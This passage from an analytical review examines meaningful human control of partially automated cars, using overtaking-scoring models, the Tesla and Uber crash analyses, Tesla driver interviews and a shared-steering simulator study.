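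Much of this comes from averaging, because four frightening seconds count for only a fifth of the path, while the discomfort of being followed builds up throughout. A cyclist might reasonably judge an overtaking car by its closest moment instead. The method allows other ways of combining the moments, so a designer could use the lowest score instead of the average. In this example, the wide pass would then be better for the cyclist by 0.45 to 0.30, a much clearer difference than 0.89 to 0.86.

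The balance factor doesn't change the ranking here, because it shrinks every score in the last column by the same proportion. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, *D* is 0.327 and *M* is 0.6, so *B* is about 0.40. (Suryana and colleagues give 0.487 for these proportions, which is the result of leaving out the division when calculating *D*.)

This is true in general because *B* depends on the weights and not on the path. For any fixed set of weights, it can't change which path is chosen, except that a weight of zero reduces every score to zero and leaves a tie. Suryana suggests that a designer who wants strict obedience to the law may need to adjust the balance factor as well as the weights, but adjusting the factor would not affect the choice. The factor could matter if software were choosing the weights, since it would push them towards equality. It also gives little protection to someone with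 a small weight. For example, a cyclist with a weight of 1% is formally included but will rarely affect the decision.

Following at 13 metres ranks above every other option in the table whatever the weights, for the same reason as in the supervision study. The published test had no such candidate. Its "conservative" path came last, so it must have stayed close enough to the cyclist to lose points. The planner's choice of which paths to propose is therefore important, because the weights can only select among those paths.

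The scoring method replaces the four categories with a list of people and their weighted reasons. Each person can have several reasons, so a developer could label one of a passenger's reasons strategic and another tactical, but the formula would not use these labels. In the test, each person had only one reason. The three reasons correspond more closely to the kinds of reason in the expert interviews, such as rule compliance, efficiency and safety, than to the four categories.

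### Who chooses the numbers

The researchers chose the numbers in both of the later models. They based the distance and time limits on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave, which is a sensible place to start. The threshold of 0.7 and the rate of 0.2 have less support. They are the same for everyone, although there is no obvious reason why a metre over the centre line should matter exactly as much to a policymaker as a second of waiting does to a driver.

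Suryana and colleagues justify the exponential curve by citing Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research on how people misjudge very low and very high probabilities. That research concerns gambles, so it offers little support for using a particular curve to model annoyance at being behind a bicycle. In the dissertation's final chapter, Suryana says that the curves were chosen for conceptual clarity and still need calibrating through experiments.

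The policymaker's score is a particularly uncertain proxy for a real policymaker's judgement. Suryana and colleagues made it fall gradually partly because experts on automated vehicles had preferred the car to overtake gently and return promptly to its lane. Those experts were not policymakers, and a police officer would probably say the car broke the rule as soon as it crossed the line. The scoring study acknowledges that some people may see compliance as all or nothing.

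Experiments could improve the curves but couldn't determine how much a cyclist should count compared with a commuter. Suryana accepts that choosing the weights and acceptable thresholds takes normative judgement, and that the results do not support using the framework in regulation as it stands. Equal weights are also a judgement, and in the published test they favoured the path that Suryana describes as having limited regard for the cyclist, although most of the experts who ranked people's intentions had put the cyclist first. According to the dissertation's conclusion, vulnerable road users consistently received the highest weight in safety-critical interactions, but the main result in chapter 4 comes from equal weights.

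The strongest argument for writing these choices down as numbers is that other people can inspect them. A regulator could see that a carmaker had given the cyclist a weight of 0.2 and ask why. Suryana and colleagues also suggest working backwards from a car's chosen path to the weights that could have produced it, without access to the carmaker's code. This would narrow the range of possible weights but rarely identify the exact ones. In the example above, a regulator who saw the car choose the close pass over the wide one could conclude only that the cyclist's weight was less than about twice the policymaker's.

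### From the simulator to the road

None of the scores in the two later models includes a term for oncoming traffic, the main danger of driving in the opposite lane. If the overtaking car and an oncoming car are both travelling at 30 km/h, they approach each other at nearly 17 metres per second, so a four-second pass needs about 67 metres of clear road. A car whose sensors reach 50 metres could start overtaking on a road that looked empty and meet another car before it finished.

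The underlying software can represent such problems. Rahmani and colleagues deliberately made a simulated car crash by giving it a half-second delay and a sensor range of 10 metres, when it needed 16.6 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The reports on the supervisor and the scoring method describe no comparable tests. Rahmani and colleagues warn that their controller settings are a proof of concept and may not suit real vehicles. Suryana adds that the controller's stability under repeated interventions still needs study.

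No drivers, cyclists or policymakers rated the simulated behaviour, so the runs can't show whether a score of 0.7 corresponds to anything people feel. The models also leave out what the people in a particular situation want. The driver's score falls at the same rate for a surgeon on the way to an emergency as for someone in no hurry, and the supervised car would cross the line for both. The car responds to the time spent behind a bicycle, which may or may not reflect the driver's reason. A better test of tracking would keep the traffic the same, vary how much of a hurry the driver is in, and check whether the car behaves differently.

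## Crashes, drivers' accounts and a simulator experiment

Researchers have used crash reports, interviews and a driving simulator to study people in partially automated cars. These studies involve actual drivers, unlike the models of a car stuck behind a cyclist, so they can show how closely a car's behaviour matched what a particular person wanted.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a rural highway in Florida drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Its sensors did not recognise the lorry, so the car gave no warning and did not brake. Investigators found no sign that the driver had tried to avoid the crash. He had ignored several earlier warnings to take the wheel. Tesla argued that the car had worked within its known limits and that the driver had not been monitoring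 it properly.

According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, the car in this crash responded to the driver's decision to hand over the steering but not to the intention to arrive safely. They call this a control gap. The driver had stopped doing what a safe arrival required, and the car could not do it instead because it did not detect the lorry or that the driver was unable to step in.

In terms of the four categories, the car failed to respond to a strategic reason, the driver's plan to arrive safely, and to a moral reason, the duty not to endanger other people on the road. The driver never tried to brake or steer, so there was no operational reason from the driver for the car to respond to. This sorting is more specific than that of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who described the reasons only as more proximal or more distal.

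The wish to arrive safely is so general that a car fails to respond to it in almost every serious crash, including crashes that no design could have prevented. Identifying this failure therefore adds little, by itself, to the fact that the car crashed. The argument's more useful point is that the car had no fallback for a driver who ignored its warnings, because an engineer can check for that before a crash.

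The evidence of the driver's intention is also weak. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio infer from the untouched controls that the driver meant to give up control. But a driver who was distracted, or who believed that Autopilot had detected the lorry, would also have left them untouched.

### Three crashes in which nobody was in control

In *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads* (2020), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues tested this crash and two from 2018 against both conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

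In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that the car had to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the system to alert the driver. The driver was distracted and reacted less than a second before the collision. In May 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and the Tesla's driver had minor injuries. The official report on that crash was still pending when Calvert and colleagues wrote their paper, so they relied on police statements in the press.

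They concluded that all three cars failed the tracking condition. They argued that, from a moral, social and legal point of view, a car about to hit something should brake or swerve, and none of the three did so adequately. They did not assign this reason to any of the four categories, but it fits the moral category best because it is a norm that applies to every car. The missing behaviour, emergency braking, was operational.

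Investigators found that the Tesla in Florida was working as designed and that the Uber car had no faults. Both cars therefore did what their designers had built them to do but failed to respond to other people's reasons. This is clearest in the Uber crash, because someone decided to disable the emergency brakes. However, Calvert and colleagues explain that crash inconsistently. In their table, they list the disabled brakes and the inattentive driver as the probable cause, but in their text they attribute the failure to software that dismissed the pedestrian as an anomaly.

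The cars also failed the tracing condition, because nobody both understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers could be expected to know that others might blame them for a crash. But research on attention shows that people who only monitor a system become slow to react, so the drivers probably didn't appreciate how poorly they would perform. The designers knew the cars' limits but used disclaimers to pass responsibility to the drivers. Calvert and colleagues suggest that responsibility might also trace back to the authorities who approve vehicles for the road, particularly in Europe.

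The paper's text and summary table disagree about whether the cars tracked the driver's reasons. According to the text, they "might in some sense" have done so, but according to the table, they did not. Both positions are defensible. The cars would have responded to the driver's steering and pedal inputs, but they did not serve the driver's wish to avoid a crash. The verdict depends on which of the driver's reasons counts, so it is incomplete unless it specifies the reason.

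Calvert and colleagues treat the three crashes as representative of many cars on the road and extend their conclusion to Levels 1 to 3 of driving automation. Three serious crashes can show that such a gap in control is possible, but not how common it is, because the sample contains no trips that went well. Calvert and colleagues also accept that a manual driver might not have avoided these crashes, and that a crash doesn't always mean someone had lost control.

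### How safe Tesla drivers felt

Interviews can cover the ordinary trips that crash reports leave out. For an earlier project, Nordhoff and colleagues had interviewed 103 Tesla drivers by video call, for 78 minutes on average. The drivers used Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a more capable system that also worked on city streets but still required constant supervision. The researchers recruited them mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had given them access to FSD Beta partly on the basis of their safety scores. These drivers were probably keener on the technology and more careful with it than the average owner.

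Suryana and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 99 of these interviews. They searched the transcripts for words about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and kept the passages where a word about safety or trust appeared within about 20 words of one of these. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it. They counted a car that did what the driver wanted as tracking the driver's reasons. The table adds up their counts for the four driving tasks.

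| Driver's feeling | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted. For example, one driver felt unsafe because the car did not speed up with the surrounding traffic. But drivers still felt safe in 13 of the 50 passages about safety where the car had not tracked their reasons.

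Part of this pattern comes from the method. The researchers learned what the car did, what the driver wanted and how the driver felt from the same few sentences. A driver explaining why they felt unsafe will naturally describe something the car did wrong, so few of those passages were likely to count as successful tracking.

The 13 exceptions are more informative. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and felt very safe because overriding the car was easy. Another often had to brake for stop signs because the car slowed too late, but had never felt unsafe. These drivers felt safe because they could correct the car's behaviour, so feeling safe is a poor measure of whether a car responds to people's reasons.

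Another exception shows why a reason's category matters. The driver described how Autopilot would move into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster about ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, because the driver had not expected the manoeuvre. But if the driver wanted to save time, the manoeuvre served a strategic reason while departing from a tactical expectation, and the single label "not tracked" does not record that difference.

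The study could identify only drivers' tactical and operational reasons. Its search words named driving tasks, so the search would find a passage about choosing a route or being fair to cyclists only if the driver also mentioned one of those tasks. The researchers probably labelled some moral reasons as something else. One driver trusted Autopilot partly because it stopped at traffic lights, which is a matter of obeying the law, but the researchers recorded the passage under braking.

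### Safety features and the carmaker's expectations

In chapter 6 of the dissertation, Suryana used the same 99 interviews to assess both tracking and tracing. The tracking analysis covered four safety features and the expectations of two parties, the drivers and the manufacturer. A feature counted as meeting the manufacturer's expectations if it behaved as Tesla had publicly described, and as meeting the drivers' expectations if they felt safe and trusted it. The table gives examples.

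| Feature | Satisfied drivers and manufacturer | Satisfied only the manufacturer | Satisfied neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Braked for a person or vehicle the driver had not seen | Braked hesitantly in heavy traffic | Braked for nothing, or missed debris |
| Collision warning | Warned of a car swerving into the lane | Warned about a turning car 200 metres ahead | Sounded alarms whenever the display restarted |
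| Blind-spot monitoring | Showed a driver without peripheral vision on one side what was there | – | Stopped working when sunlight blinded a camera |
| Lane-keeping | Kept the car centred on long motorway trips | Passed too close to parked cars | Drove straight on in a turning lane |

Lane-keeping and blind-spot monitoring satisfied both parties in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings were much less consistent. Drivers never reported feeling positive about a feature that failed to work as Tesla described, but they were sometimes unhappy with one that worked as described.

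The turning-lane case is harder to classify than the table suggests. Suryana counts it as a failure to meet the manufacturer's expectations, but also remarks that the feature was still working as intended because it kept the car in its lane. That is an operational success, but the car was in the wrong lane for going straight on. An analyst has to consider the manoeuvre and the rules of the road, as well as the steering, to call the whole episode a failure.

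Before starting the analysis, Suryana limited it to safety and classified every safety expectation as tactical. This classification is hard to reconcile with the expert interviews, where safety appeared at all four behavioural levels. The manufacturer's expectation that the car would meet regulatory requirements for avoiding collisions was also classified as tactical, although legal requirements belong in the moral category. Suryana recommends that later studies include comfort, legal compliance and saving time.

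Nobody interviewed Tesla's engineers or managers either. The "manufacturer's expectations" come from the company's published descriptions, which may differ from what the features' designers intended.

### Drivers who accept responsibility and stop watching

Suryana assessed tracing using Tesla's instructions that drivers stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel (which Suryana classed as knowledge), be able to correct the car (capability), and accept responsibility for it (moral awareness). The interviews had included questions on these points, so the analysis did not depend on a keyword search.

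Nineteen drivers explicitly agreed that they had to keep control and responsibility. "The responsibility is definitely mine," one said. Thirty-nine said they kept both hands on the wheel and 13 said they kept one on it, but some rested a hand on it just heavily enough to stop the car's reminders, or jiggled it when a reminder appeared. Several paid less attention when using Autopilot on a familiar motorway, and many said they were more alert with FSD Beta, which they considered riskier. Others found that automation made them more attentive because they could look further ahead instead of concentrating on the lane.

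Suryana concluded that Tesla's systems did not fully meet either condition. They fell short on tracing because drivers accepted responsibility in principle but became less ready to act on it once they trusted the car. According to one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, people feel responsible during automated driving only if they keep seeing the situation as potentially hazardous.

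If that is right, tracking and tracing can conflict in a partially automated car. Lane-keeping did well on tracking because it was reliable, and drivers paid least attention on the motorways where they relied on it most. Making the car respond better to drivers' reasons could therefore weaken tracing, unless someone other than the driver took on more of the responsibility.

The tracing criteria are also narrower than the theory. Keeping both hands on the wheel shows that a driver is following instructions but does not show that the driver understands what the car can do. Taking the criteria from Tesla's instructions means accepting the company's view that the driver is the responsible person, which is part of what a tracing analysis should examine. Drivers who know they are on video may also exaggerate how careful they are.

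### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

George and colleagues designed a simulator experiment to study meaningful human control. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they tested 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers in Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that a motor could turn. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along 1.4 kilometres of rural road, overtaking nine slower vehicles while five came the other way. The drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer.

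The experiment compared two ways of sharing control:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and each feels the other's force.
- In traded control, only one of them steers. The automation lets go when the driver applies more than a small force, and gradually takes over again once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

Each participant drove once manually and then four times in each mode, in random order. On every automated drive, the car headed towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not steered away. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such mistakes and that they needed to intervene. After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

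The table compares the two modes. The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means a higher value in traded control.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | More | −1.37 | < 0.001 |
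| Conflict between driver and automation | Less | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Steering reversals | Fewer | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Jerkiness | Less | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from the planned path | More | −0.10 | 0.48 |

Drivers in shared control reacted sooner, used less force, took over more often and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist than in traded control. These results confirmed four of the eight predictions. The two largest differences, in reaction time and takeovers, may come partly from how George and colleagues defined these measures in each mode. In shared control, a reaction or takeover began when the driver's force started to oppose the automation's. In traded control, it began when the driver's force made the automation let go.

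George and colleagues also made 15 predictions about how the measures would relate to the ratings, and confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). This result would also pass the stricter threshold of 0.0033 that a cautious analyst might use instead of 0.05 to account for the 15 tests.

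Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), although this result would not pass the stricter test. One explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. But their statistical model already accounts for the mode, so the slope compares drives within each mode. Complacency could still explain the later reactions within a mode.

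In exploratory comparisons, participants rated shared control higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. Their ratings of responsibility were high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

### Why steering data can't establish responsibility

Steering data can reveal some failures of tracking because the driver and the automation act on the same wheel. If the driver pushes left while the motor pushes right, the automation isn't doing what the driver wants at that moment. This conflict is direct evidence about the driver's operational reason, but not about the reason behind it. The driver may be avoiding a motorcyclist or may just prefer to change lanes later. George and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had put the motorcyclist in the scenario.

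The link between conflict and feeling understood is also weaker evidence of tracking than it seems. As George and colleagues point out, the automation followed a path recorded in advance and never adapted to anyone's intentions. A driver who happened to like that path would feel little resistance and might well feel understood. But the automation would have aimed for the same path if the driver had wanted something else, so it was not tracking the driver's reasons, even though the car as a whole responded to the driver's steering.

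Tracing depends on what a person understands and accepts, and how they steer is not a reliable sign of either. Two drivers could swerve around the motorcyclist in the same way, even if one believed a crash would have been their own fault and the other blamed the carmaker. Responsibility may also trace back to an engineer who isn't driving the car.

The results fit this. George and colleagues expected drivers to feel more responsible if they took over more often or moved the car further from its planned path, but found no evidence of either. The p-value for takeovers, 0.900, looks like a misprint, since slopes of similar size in the same table have much lower values. In written comments, participants gave other explanations. One felt more responsible because they did not trust an unfamiliar system. Another felt less responsible when the automation seemed to force a manoeuvre, and a third felt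 less responsible when they were not holding the wheel.

The ratings cover only part of tracing, because they measure whether drivers are aware of their responsibility, not whether others could fairly trace a crash back to them. Participants had just heard that they needed to intervene, and George and colleagues suggest that this was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limitations made the role hard to fulfil.

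Suryana concludes from this experiment that driving data can reveal tracking at the level of particular events but can't establish tracing without other evidence. The conclusion about tracing is sound, but the one about tracking goes further than the measurements support. The only confirmed link with the ratings involved conflict averaged over a whole drive, and the two measures of a single event, reaction time and time to collision, did not relate to the ratings as predicted. The evidence for looking at particular events comes mainly from participants' comments about badly timed manoeuvres and sudden forces on the wheel.

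### Categories that nobody put to the test

None of these studies could have shown that the scheme needs three or five categories instead of four. The crash analyses did not use the four categories, and the interview studies covered only some of them. In the simulator, everyone drove the same road at the same speed, so differences between people's strategic reasons could hardly matter. George and colleagues based their questions on a separate list of properties of systems under meaningful human control, which does not divide reasons into these categories.

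A study testing the four categories would need to cover reasons from all of them and allow for reasons that fit none. It could check whether a car that fails to respond to one tactical reason is also likely to fail to respond to other tactical reasons. If it were just as likely to fail to respond to strategic or moral reasons, knowing that a reason was tactical would barely help predict how the car would behave.
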